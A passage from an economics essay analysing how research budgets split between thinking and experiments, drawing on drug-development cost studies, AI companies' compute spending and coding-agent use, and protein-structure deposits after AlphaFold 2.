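The experimental share probably changed less than the clinical share. If a quarter of clinical spending goes to thinking and half of preclinical spending goes to experiments, the experimental share rises from 61 to 67 percent and then stays level. Companies were also paying for more thinking as their trials grew. DiMasi and colleagues cite figures from PhRMA, the American industry's trade association, showing that scientific and professional research staff grew 7.4 percent a year between 1980 and 2000, a fourfold increase overall.

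### Bigger trials, then more failures

Clinical costs rose at first because companies spent more on trials for each drug, and later mostly because a larger share of drugs failed. Between the 1991 and 2003 studies, the chance of approval barely changed, but spending on trials for each drug that entered them rose fourfold, from about $20 million to $79 million in 2013 dollars. Between the 2003 and 2016 studies, that spending rose only 45 percent, to $114 million, while the number of drugs a company had to test for each approval rose from 4.7 to 8.5.

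By this calculation, failures were the bigger cause of the later increase. DiMasi and colleagues get a different ranking by changing one factor at a time. Higher spending in each phase would by itself have raised the full cost of a drug by 82.5 percent, while worse odds of success would have raised it by 47.3 percent. The rankings differ because fewer drugs were reaching Phase III, which held down average spending per drug. That counts as a saving on trials in the first calculation and as a partial offset to the worse odds in the second.

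Failures also help explain why the clinical share stayed flat. A company that needs 8.5 drugs in trials for each approval has to discover 8.5 drugs, so a higher failure rate raises both preclinical and clinical costs per approval. Preclinical spending per drug entering trials grew about 50 percent between the 2003 and 2016 studies, close to the growth in clinical spending.

### How far to trust the shares

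The clinical share depends entirely on the third step of the calculation, which uses company totals rather than figures for individual drugs. The five-year gap matters little, because a four- or six-year gap would put the 2016 share at 68 or 71 percent. The companies' definitions are a bigger worry, because the 2003 study reports that spending on basic research varied so much between companies that they may have classified early work differently.

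Nobody outside the studies can check the data, because the companies supplied it in confidence. Drug companies and firms that serve them partly fund the Tufts centre where DiMasi works, although the 2003 and 2016 studies had no external funding. Two university programmes, at Rochester and Duke, helped pay for the 1991 study. *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs* (Love, 2016), a briefing for a group that campaigns on drug prices, describes DiMasi and his two co-authors on the latest study as industry consultants. Companies that want to defend high prices have a reason to overstate the total cost, but it is less obvious why they would distort the split between laboratory and trial costs.

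Independent researchers have generally found lower totals. Wouters, McKee and Luyten, in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine* (2020), used public filings for 63 of the 355 drugs that American regulators approved between 2009 and 2018. They estimated a median cost of $985 million and a mean of $1.3 billion, including failures and the cost of capital. All three work at universities. Most earlier estimates came from researchers with financial ties to the industry, according to *average cost of developing a new drug*, the London School of Economics' announcement of the results. However, the sample leans towards smaller companies, and *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* suggests that large companies' higher trial costs may explain part of the gap with DiMasi's figures.

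In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimate that developing a new drug costs $879 million, or $516 million without the cost of capital. They worked for the US health department and a consulting firm, and based their estimate on negotiated contracts for clinical trials. If we leave out regulatory review and studies after approval, clinical trials make up 69 percent of the cost, exactly as in the 2016 study. But this isn't independent confirmation, because Sertkaya and colleagues had no good data on preclinical costs and took the ratio of preclinical to clinical costs from DiMasi.

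*R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021), a literature review, found that the few studies with a breakdown put clinical development at 50 to 58 percent of total R&D costs. That range is close to DiMasi's estimate with the cost of capital included. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because there are few breakdowns and at least one depends on another.

The most recent estimate comes from *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, a study by Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) at the research institute RAND. It compares the total research spending of 264 companies with the number of months patients spent in their trials (patient-months). With larger companies weighted more heavily, companies with 1 percent more patient-months spent 0.92 percent more on research, and each extra patient-month was associated with about $6,500 of spending.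 The estimated cost of a drug approved in 2019 had a median of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion. Excluding two drugs lowers the mean by about a quarter.

Companies that run more trials also discover more drugs, and the spending figures include early research, so spending would track patient-months even if trials were a minority of the cost. The close link between the two therefore doesn't show that trials dominate research budgets. A more useful fact is that spending per patient-month changed little between 2014 and 2019 after inflation. It should have fallen if trials had been taking up a growing share of research budgets at a constant price per patient-month.

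All these studies leave out public research. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* (2023) calculates that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent $1.44 billion on basic or applied research for each drug approved between 2010 and 2019, or $599 million if we spread basic research over all the drugs that may draw on it. Adding these amounts to the out-of-pocket costs in the 2016 study would lower the clinical share from 69 percent to roughly 34 or 48 percent. (The samples and price years differ, so this is only approximate.)

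### The industry's yearly accounts

PhRMA's members reported that Phases I to III took 29 percent of their research spending in 1999, and studies after approval took another 12 percent. Much of the gap between these figures and a clinical share of 70 percent comes from categories such as safety testing and drug formulation, which PhRMA lists separately but which belong partly to the clinical period. Some of the members' research spending also goes to improving drugs already on the market.

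Growth also explains part of the gap. This year's preclinical spending will lead to trials about five years from now, when the industry will be larger. If research spending grows 10 percent a year and clinical trials make up 70 percent of what each drug costs to develop, they will make up only 59 percent of spending in a single year's accounts. If growth then slows to 2 percent, that share will rise to 68 percent without any change in how companies develop drugs. A reader of the yearly figures could easily mistake the slowdown for a shift towards experiments.

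The companies in DiMasi's surveys divided their research budgets in much the same way for four decades. They spent 73 to 75 percent on new drugs of their own, about 10 percent on drugs they had licensed or bought, and around 16 percent on existing products.

### Why trials grew

Growth in the number of patients explains most of the increase in clinical costs between the 1991 and 2003 studies. DiMasi and colleagues used outside data to show that the average number of patients per application for approval rose from about 2,300 in the 1980s to 5,600 in the late 1990s and early 2000s, or 7.5 percent a year. Medical prices outpaced general inflation by about 3.6 percent a year. Together, these increases imply growth of 11.4 percent a year, close to the 11.8 percent annual growth in the companies' clinical costs per approved drug.

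The price increase alone would not have raised the clinical share much. Over 13 years, it made trials about 58 percent more expensive relative to other goods. If laboratory prices followed general inflation and the elasticity of substitution between the two stages was 0.5, the ratio of clinical to preclinical spending should have risen by about a quarter, but it tripled. Companies were running much larger trials for reasons that had little to do with relative prices.

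The number of procedures per patient also rose between 1990 and 1997, by 27 percent in Phase III, 90 percent in Phase II and 120 percent in Phase I. A typical Phase III trial collected nearly 500,000 data points in 2002 and more than 900,000 in 2012, according to research that DiMasi and colleagues cite. Combined with the increases in patient numbers and prices, these increases would imply that costs grew more than they did, so economies of scale must have offset some of them.

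The 2003 study suggests two reasons trials needed more patients, though its data can't test either. Companies had shifted towards chronic and degenerative diseases, whose treatments take longer to show an effect. They also increasingly tested new drugs against existing ones instead of placebos, because insurers and health systems wanted evidence of better value.

Comparing two effective drugs is expensive because the difference between them tends to be small, and the number of patients needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to its square. If a drug improves symptoms by 10 points compared with a placebo but only 5 points compared with the best existing drug, a trial against the existing drug needs four times as many patients as a trial against the placebo. As medicine improves, showing that the next drug is even better takes a larger trial, however clever its designers are.

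The effect of regulation is harder to separate from other causes, but diabetes drugs offer a fairly clear case. In late 2008, after concerns about the heart risks of an approved drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked companies developing diabetes drugs to assess such risks more thoroughly. Average clinical development time rose from 4.7 years for diabetes drugs approved in 2000–2008 to 6.7 years for those approved in 2009–2014. The number of randomised patients in applications rose more than 2.5-fold, and the total time they spent in trials rose more than fourfold. As noted earlier, rules like this raise the experimental share at any elasticity of substitution.

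### Eroom's law

Rising trial costs are part of a longer decline. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and three co-authors showed that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. The total fall was around 80-fold. They called the pattern Eroom's law, which is Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) spelled backwards, and proposed four main causes:

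- **The "better than the Beatles" problem.** New drugs have to compete with an ever larger catalogue of good old ones, many of them now cheap generics.
- **The cautious regulator.** Each safety failure leads to stricter rules, which regulators rarely relax later.
- **The tendency to throw money at it.** Research had paid well for decades, so companies kept adding people and projects.
- **The bias towards basic research and brute force.** Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances in patients.

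The first two causes make trials larger and so shift spending towards experiments. The third, throwing money at research, raises spending on both experiments and the rest of research. The fourth raises early spending directly, and also adds to trial costs if poorly chosen drugs later fail in patients. Eroom's law is therefore compatible with a rising, flat or falling share of spending on experiments, so the long fall in productivity is not in itself evidence that thinking and experiment are complements.

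The decline in new drugs per dollar seems to have stopped around 2010. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues reported that the number had begun to rise again. They attributed the rise mostly to better information, such as genetic evidence that a target matters in human disease, which helps companies choose drugs and drop weak ones sooner. The DiMasi series largely predates any such improvement, since its last drugs entered trials in 2007.

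### Did cheaper screening push money into trials?

Laboratory work in drug discovery has already become much cheaper. According to Scannell and his co-authors, combinatorial chemistry, which makes large families of related compounds at once, raised the number of molecules a chemist could produce in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. The cost of screening compounds against a protein fell about tenfold from the mid-1990s. If laboratory work and trials are complements, spending should have moved towards trials.

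DiMasi and colleagues found that the growth of preclinical costs slowed from 7.8 to 2.3 percent a year between drugs approved in the 1980s and those approved in the 1990s, and they suggested that new technologies were responsible. The next study undermines this explanation. It found that preclinical costs then grew 9.6 percent a year, faster than clinical costs, even though companies had better tools and longer experience with them. The early slowdown may have been a one-off saving, or companies may have responded to cheap screening by searching far more widely. In any case, the growth in patient numbers and medical prices was enough to explain the jump in clinical trials' share of costs.

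Screening is also an experiment, so cheaper screening mainly tests whether one kind of experiment complements another. It says less about thinking.

In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Jim Bosley give a different account of what went wrong. Companies choose drugs for human trials using models, such as cell cultures, diseased mice or computer predictions. They argue that the most important factor is a model's predictive validity, which is the correlation between a candidate's score in the model and its value in patients. They calculate that raising this correlation by 0.1 can be worth as much as screening 10 or even 100 times as many candidates.

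A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose a company screens many candidates and picks the one with the highest score, and that scores and true values both follow a bell curve. The pick's expected true value is the correlation between scores and true values multiplied by the expected top score, which rises very slowly with the number of candidates.

| Correlation with results in patients | Candidates screened | Expected value of the pick, in standard deviations above average |
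|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 10,000 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 100,000 | 1.32 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 1.30 |

This would explain how companies could make screening so much cheaper and still see more of their drugs fail. DiMasi and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the success rate fell because a large number of new, poorly validated targets led companies to take more doubtful drugs into trials. They also mention two other possible explanations, more cautious regulators and a move into diseases where the science is harder, but they can't tell from their data which of the three is right.

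The cost figures support Scannell and Bosley's emphasis on choosing better drugs. If all preclinical work in the 2016 study were free and nothing else changed, each approved drug would cost $430 million less. If drugs instead passed through the trial phases at the rates in the 2003 study, with the cost of each phase and the preclinical cost per drug unchanged, each approved drug would cost about $470 million less.

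Better prediction would also cut spending on trials per approved drug by 29 percent, because better choices would replace some of the testing. But the clinical share of the budget would rise from 69 to 74 percent, since more drugs would survive to the expensive Phase III and spending on discovery would fall by an even larger percentage. A rising share for trials in drug development can therefore be a sign that thinking has replaced experiments.

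## What do the budgets of AI companies show?

AI companies should be among the first to show how research budgets change when thinking gets cheaper, because their researchers use the newest AI systems before anyone else. Their budgets also change faster than those of any other research industry. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending on computing and infrastructure has grown about threefold a year.

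AI companies' budgets are unusually hard to classify because the companies rent similar chips for almost everything. The same chip can run an experiment and, later that day, an AI research assistant.

| What the computing does | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Test runs that try out an idea | Experiment |
| AI agents that write research code or analyse results | Cognition |
| Final training of a released model | Neither, since it is closer to making the product |
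| Generating artificial training data | Experiment or final training, depending on which run uses the data |
| Answering customers' requests | Not research |

Published accounts combine several of these rows, and none of those below shows research inference (the second row) separately.

### The accounts, company by company

OpenAI spent $7.8 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025. About $5 billion of the 2024 total went on computing. In 2025, $10.6 billion went to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing at the time.

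Epoch AI has compiled a breakdown of costs for three other companies. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, published detailed accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic are less certain because they come from press reports of the company's "optimistic" projections in late 2025.

| Company and period | Computing for research and training | Costs to compare it with | Computing as a share of the two |
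|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2.8 billion (all other research costs) | 64 percent |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.6 billion (payments to Microsoft) | $8.6 billion (all other research costs) | 55 percent or more |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion (staff and all other costs except computing) | 59 percent |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million (all staff) | 75 percent |
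| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million (all staff) | 72 percent |

These figures show the share spent on computing, which is not the same as the share spent on experiments. For the last three companies, staff costs include people who do no research, such as sales staff, so computing's share of the research budget alone must be higher. If half of MiniMax's staff costs were for research, computing would make up 86 percent of its research budget.

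The shares in the two OpenAI rows, 64 percent for 2024 and 55 percent for 2025, aren't directly comparable because their categories differ. The 2025 figure is based on the assumption that all the payments to Microsoft were for computing, and it leaves out other suppliers. If those suppliers received another $1.7 billion for research computing, the share would be the same as in 2024. The remaining costs may also include stock-based pay, which rises with the company's valuation.

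Anthropic's stock-market prospectus has newer figures, but they don't show what share of spending went to experiments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company's compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. That expense includes the cost of serving customers, and revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion.

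We can't tell how much of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026 was left for research, because we don't know how much went to serving customers. The previous year's ratio is too high to use as an estimate. In Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025, serving customers cost $2.7 billion, or 60 percent of the $4.5 billion in revenue. The same ratio would put the cost for the first half of 2026 at $9.8 billion, which is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing and infrastructure, so serving customers must have become much cheaper relative to revenue.

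### How much of the computing goes on final training?

These figures include spending on final training, which has to be subtracted before they can be used to judge spending on experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three companies spent on final training.

| Company | Research and training computing | Final training | Final training's share |
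|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6 percent |
| Z.ai, July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3 percent |
| MiniMax, October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6 percent |

For the two Chinese companies, they took total spending from the listing documents and worked out the cost of final training themselves:

1. They listed the models that each company released, shifting the window by one quarter because a company pays for a model's research some months before the release.
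2. They took the number of arithmetic operations in each model's training from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range where the company had disclosed too little.
3. They divided the operations by what a chip really achieves in an hour, which is 15 to 35 percent of its theoretical maximum in the main stage of training.
4. They multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00.

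On the chips Denain and Wu assume, a run of 10^24 operations takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million if the chips work at 25 percent of their maximum speed and cost $2 an hour. With the least and most favourable values in their ranges for speed and price, the same run costs $5.6 million and $1.2 million respectively. To account for this spread, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks, uses chips less efficiently, and they give two conflicting ranges for its efficiency (5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix).

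MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. The model cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, and the central estimate of $18 million is about 40 percent of the company's spending on final training in 2025. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research that went into them.

Epoch AI's two pages give MiniMax totals of $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025 and $142 million for the last nine of those months, so the totals must have been calculated differently. The Z.ai total covers only rented computing, not the company's own machines.

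Even so, all three estimates are well below half, and only very large errors would change that. Excluding final training from both computing spending and total spending lowers computing's share from 64 to 62 percent at OpenAI in 2024, from 75 to about 70 percent at MiniMax and from 72 to about 69 percent at Z.ai. The remaining computing spending goes mostly to test runs, artificial data and models the companies never released.

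### An older estimate from computer vision

Computing seems to have mattered less in AI research a decade ago. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated how progress on two computer-vision tasks depended on computing and on researchers. Their results imply a capital share, meaning computing's share, of 29 to 44 percent. They inferred this from research results rather than spending, but as explained earlier, it should match computing's share of spending if research has constant returns and the researchers chose the cheapest mix.

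AI companies' shares of 59 to 75 percent are much higher. Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of organisation, since a university group working on image recognition never had OpenAI's budget. If the rest reflects a real increase, a fall in the cost of thinking is unlikely to have caused it. AI agents did little research in 2024, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the median researcher as making only modest use of them even at the start of 2026. Bigger models, which need bigger tests, are a more plausible cause.

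### Two estimates from the same budgets

Whitfill and Wu are the only researchers here who try to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, directly from AI companies' budgets. They use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They treat employees as the only source of thinking because they assume AI systems contributed nothing before 2025.

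They needed four numbers for each observation:

- **Headcount** comes from PitchBook, a business database.
- **Pay** comes from DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's filings for 2016 to 2018. They filled the gaps from job advertisements, visa records and salary websites.
- **The price of computing** is the rental price of the chips that each company probably used, per arithmetic operation.
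- **Research computing** is one third of the computing used to train that year's models. The ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, and they apply it to every company in every year.

Whitfill and Wu's first model treats labor and computing itself as the two inputs. They estimate the elasticity σ as the slope of a line relating the logarithm of computing per employee to the logarithm of pay divided by the price of computing. They give each company its own intercept and find a slope of 2.58, which makes labor and computing strong substitutes in this model.

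Their second model assumes that researchers need tests at close to the scale of the largest models. The input is now the number of such tests a company can run, which is its research computing divided by the computing used in a frontier training run. The estimate would be the same if researchers could learn from runs at a fixed fraction of that scale, because this would only multiply the number of tests by a constant. This model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that the company needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions.

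The same record can support both models because wages lost share to computing in either case. The models differ on whether the input that gained share became cheaper or more expensive. Suppose, for example, that over a decade computing becomes 10 times cheaper relative to pay, the frontier run grows 400-fold, and spending on computing rises 40-fold relative to spending on wages.

| Input | Price relative to pay | Quantity per employee | Implied σ |
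|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | falls 10-fold | rises 400-fold | 2.6 |
| Frontier-scale experiments | rises 40-fold | unchanged | 0 |

In the first row, spending moved towards an input that was getting cheaper, as happens with substitutes. In the second row, each experiment uses 400 times as much computing at a tenth of the price, so it costs 40 times as much. Spending therefore moved towards the input that was getting more expensive, which is the pattern expected of complements. Choosing between the models means assuming how the need for computing has changed, which is an example of the identification problem discussed earlier.

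### Which model is more believable?

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. They say the data for the first, raw computing, are better, but it fails a test they propose. If raw computing were the right input, adding the size of the training runs to the regression shouldn't change the estimate, but doing so changes it from 2.58 to −0.10.

That test is weaker than it sounds. Research computing is always a third of training computing in their data, so the outcome, research computing per employee, already contains training computing, the variable they add. With training computing held constant, only headcount can vary. The −0.10 therefore means that, at a given level of training computing, headcount was about the same whether pay was high or low relative to the price of chips. This finding is much narrower than one about how many experiments researchers need.

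The fixed ratio also makes the number of frontier-scale experiments the same in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's work, in which other research computing at OpenAI in 2024 was about nine times final training, rather than a third of it. Cheryl Wu is a co-author of both. The press report may have counted much more than final runs as training. An error in the ratio would cancel out if it were the same size in every year, but not if it grew or shrank over the decade.

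The first estimate is less stable than the text of their paper suggests.

| Version | σ with computing as the input | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for the price of computing | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

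Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But 0.89 is below one, so in that version computing and labour are weak complements, even in the model that is supposed to show they are substitutes. The standard error is 0.10, so the estimate is not clearly different from one. Neither is the estimate from 2020 onwards, which is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67.

The experiments model also has a problem, because a σ of zero at frontier scale is hard to reconcile with Forethought's point that algorithmic progress did not slow as near-frontier experiments became scarcer.

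### Equity pay and rapid hiring

AI researchers receive much of their pay in shares, which salary data don't include. Whitfill and Wu use salary data and assume that salaries make up 40 percent of total pay. They argue that the percentage doesn't matter as long as it stays constant, because a constant factor changes the line's starting level but not its slope.

It probably hasn't stayed constant at companies whose valuations rose so steeply. If total pay in the made-up example rose three times as much as salaries did, computing became 30 times cheaper relative to pay rather than 10 times, and the σ in the first row falls from 2.6 to 1.8. For σ to fall to one, total pay would have to rise 40 times as much as salaries. Equity pay could account for a good part of the high estimate, but there would have to be other errors too for the true σ to be below one, which would make the two complements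 rather than substitutes.

One problem with rapid hiring is that PitchBook counts all employees, and a company that has just launched a successful product hires many people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu again assume a constant ratio, this time between research staff and other staff. If researchers fell from, say, 80 to 40 percent of employees, computing per researcher rose by twice the factor that the data show. In the example, σ would then be 2.9 instead of 2.6, so correcting this error would strengthen the case that thinking and experiment are substitutes.

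The second problem is that a company can sometimes rent more chips within weeks, while finding and training good researchers takes longer. During a boom it may therefore have far more computing per researcher than it would choose if hiring were instant. The regression attributes all of that computing to relative prices, which makes the estimate of σ too high. The check with local wages doesn't fix this, because it addresses the possibility that some third factor, such as researchers becoming more productive, raised both their pay and the amount of computing they used. The data cover only four companies for a handful of years each, which is too little to support much further analysis.

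### Agents as a new cognition cost

Since 2024, the last year in those data, AI companies have begun to buy large amounts of thinking in the form of computing. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher used more than $600 a day of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own), valued at the list prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. The average must therefore be at least $940 a day, even if the bottom half of researchers used none.

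OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent running time for each workday of human labour in its research organisation. Until June, total agent running time had been below total human working time.

These numbers were soon out of date. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for October: $2,400 a day for the median researcher and 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. A fourfold rise in about two months matches the rate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Growth had started earlier. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

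To see how this could change the experimental share, suppose a researcher costs $4,000 a working day, or about $1 million a year including stock, and uses $6,000 a day of experimental computing. Both amounts are assumptions, and only the agent costs come from OpenAI.

| | Pay | Agents | Experimental computing | Experimental share | All computing as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | $4,000 | $0 | $6,000 | 60 percent | 60 percent |
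| Agents at August's level | $4,000 | $600 | $6,000 | 57 percent | 62 percent |
| Agents at October's level | $4,000 | $2,400 | $6,000 | 48 percent | 68 percent |
| The same, with 60 percent more experimental computing | $4,000 | $2,400 | $9,600 | 60 percent | 75 percent |
| The same, with twice the experimental computing | $4,000 | $2,400 | $12,000 | 65 percent | 78 percent |

If experimental computing doesn't grow, the experimental share of the budget falls by 12 points while computing's share rises by 8. Someone who treated all computing in the accounts as experimental would wrongly conclude that the experimental share had risen.

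List prices overstate what the agents cost OpenAI, which doesn't pay itself a profit margin. At half the list price, October's use would lower the share from 60 to 54 percent, rather than to 48 percent. But chips running agents can't serve paying customers, so the price a customer would have paid is a defensible measure of what the company gives up.

The researchers value the agents fairly highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically trade 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team member costs $4,000 a day, that access is worth $1,600 per team member per day, less than the $2,400 list price of October's use. The comparison is loose, but people tend to use a tool past the point where it is worth its full price when somebody else is paying. The survey is evidence about τ, the elasticity between human and AI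 thinking, rather than about σ.

### Why the agent figures don't reveal σ

OpenAI's figures are compatible with almost any value of σ. If October's agents double the useful thinking a researcher gets done in a day, two days' worth of thinking costs $6,400, so the effective price of one day's worth has fallen by 20 percent, from $4,000 to $3,200.

If experimental computing stayed at $6,000 and its price didn't change, the implied σ is 3.1. If the amount of computing grew by 60 percent, σ is one. If it doubled, σ is zero, because thinking and experiments have grown at the same rate. OpenAI says only that its available computing has grown significantly since 2025, without giving an amount or saying how much of it goes to experiments.

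In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the series began in January 2025, though the series doesn't measure what the experiments cost. OpenAI notes that the record coincided with wider use of its agents. More computing would also have raised the number, as would a move to smaller tests, which are easier to run in bulk once an agent writes the code.

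The quantity of computing may also be fixed in the short run. If so, we can learn little about σ from the share. There was evidence of this in August, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after finding signs of dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent, and about 85 percent of the freed computing went to other models. Researchers evidently had other runs waiting, as we would expect if the company rations computing. OpenAI lists computing as a limit on progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

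A company that expects its researchers to stay this productive has a reason to buy more chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic would scale up research computing in proportion to the help its researchers get from AI. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but Tadepalli counts the extra computing as a separate cause and puts AI's share below half.

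He illustrates the argument with a formula in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and research computing to the power 0.45, though he says his main conclusion doesn't depend on it. In a Cobb–Douglas function like this one, computing would stay at 45 percent of the research budget however far the price of thinking fell. Anthropic's 2025 figures suggest that computing's share starts higher. Computing makes up 52 percent of the total even after final training is subtracted at the highest of Denain and Wu's three rates, and the other 48 percent covers all other spending, including office rent and the sales team.

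## Has AI shifted spending toward experiments in laboratories and drug companies?

There is no clear sign yet that AI has shifted spending toward experiments. Structural biologists kept running experiments after AI made one of their hardest problems almost free to solve, and they may now run more than before. But this evidence is about the number of experiments, not the amount spent on them. At two drug companies built around AI, the share of research spending that goes to clinical trials or outside contractors has recently fallen.

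### Protein structures after AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. Researchers usually fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein or photograph frozen copies of it in an electron microscope. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, put the cost at $100,000 or more per structure.

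AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a blind test in 2020, its predictions scored almost 90 out of 100 on average, about the level the test's assessors treat as being as accurate as an experiment. Until 2016, winning programs had rarely scored above 40. DeepMind put 365,000 predictions online for free in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

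If AI can replace experiments anywhere, it should do so in the study of protein structures, because it predicts the same structure that the experiment was meant to find. Journals require authors to deposit new experimental structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, so we can check whether the experiments stopped.

| Year | Structures deposited |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 8,878 |
| 2016 | 11,614 |
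| 2019 | 13,377 |
| 2020 | 15,436 |
| 2021 | 14,573 |
| 2022 | 16,344 |
| 2023 | 17,064 |
| 2024 | 19,322 |
| 2025 | 20,974 |

The figures up to 2024 come from wwPDB's *Statistics For PDB Structures That Are Deposited And Processed By Year* (2025), and the last from RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*. (wwPDB is the international partnership that runs the archive, and RCSB PDB is its American member.)

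Whether growth in deposits has accelerated depends on the baseline. Deposits grew 9.5 percent a year between 2021 and 2025, twice the rate of 2010 to 2019. But from 2000 to 2019, growth averaged 8.3 percent a year, and at that rate deposits would have reached about 21,600 in 2025, slightly more than they did.

Electron microscopy accounts for nearly all the growth since 2016. It produced 45 percent of deposits in 2025, or about 9,500 structures, while all other methods together produced about 11,500, hardly more than in 2016. Its use was growing rapidly well before AlphaFold 2. RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* lists 57 structures from electron microscopy released in 2010 and 412 in 2016. Better detectors and software would probably have kept the number rising without AlphaFold 2, so the whole increase can't be attributed to it.

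Hill and Stein use a stricter count. They keep only one of the near-identical structures that a team deposits on the same day, and leave out coronavirus structures and molecules other than proteins. On this count, which runs to early 2024, the rate of deposits barely changed after AlphaFold 2. More than 60 percent of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the predictions came out, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects. They also didn't shift much toward proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. AlphaFold's average confidence score for the proteins they chose fell by only one point, compared with a standard deviation of more than ten.

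One reason to keep experimenting is that a prediction typically shows a protein in its default state, while a biologist may need to know its shape when a drug is attached. Predictions also contain errors. In one comparison that Hill and Stein cite, about 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. Experiments may also continue because specialists with secure jobs prefer to keep doing what they are good at. Leading journals still publish experimental structures at about the same rate as before, which counts somewhat against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

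There is better evidence that predictions make experiments easier. To turn X-ray data into a structure, crystallographers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold 2, they used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins that had no solved relative. The gap has since shrunk to less than 10 points. By early 2024, more than half of the structures without a solved relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10 percent of the others. (These figures cover structures solved with the shortcut whose authors reported a starting model.)

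Predictions can also suggest new experiments. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her team knew that an egg protein called Bouncer was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure of another protein led them to suspect that three sperm proteins act together to recognise Bouncer, and they ran further experiments to confirm it.

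### More experiments or different ones?

Researchers who adopted AlphaFold 2 deposited more structures, by 45 percent per researcher and 27 percent per laboratory. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) estimated this by matching scientists who had cited AlphaFold 2 with others who had similar fields, locations and publication records, then comparing how their output changed after the first citation.

Scientists who adopted other leading methods showed no comparable increase, which makes it less likely that the increase merely reflects ambitious scientists adopting every new tool. Timing is a harder problem, since a scientist may turn to AlphaFold because a new project already involves many structures. Even after matching, the laboratories that later adopted AlphaFold deposited noticeably more structures from the start. Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges that Google DeepMind supported the work.

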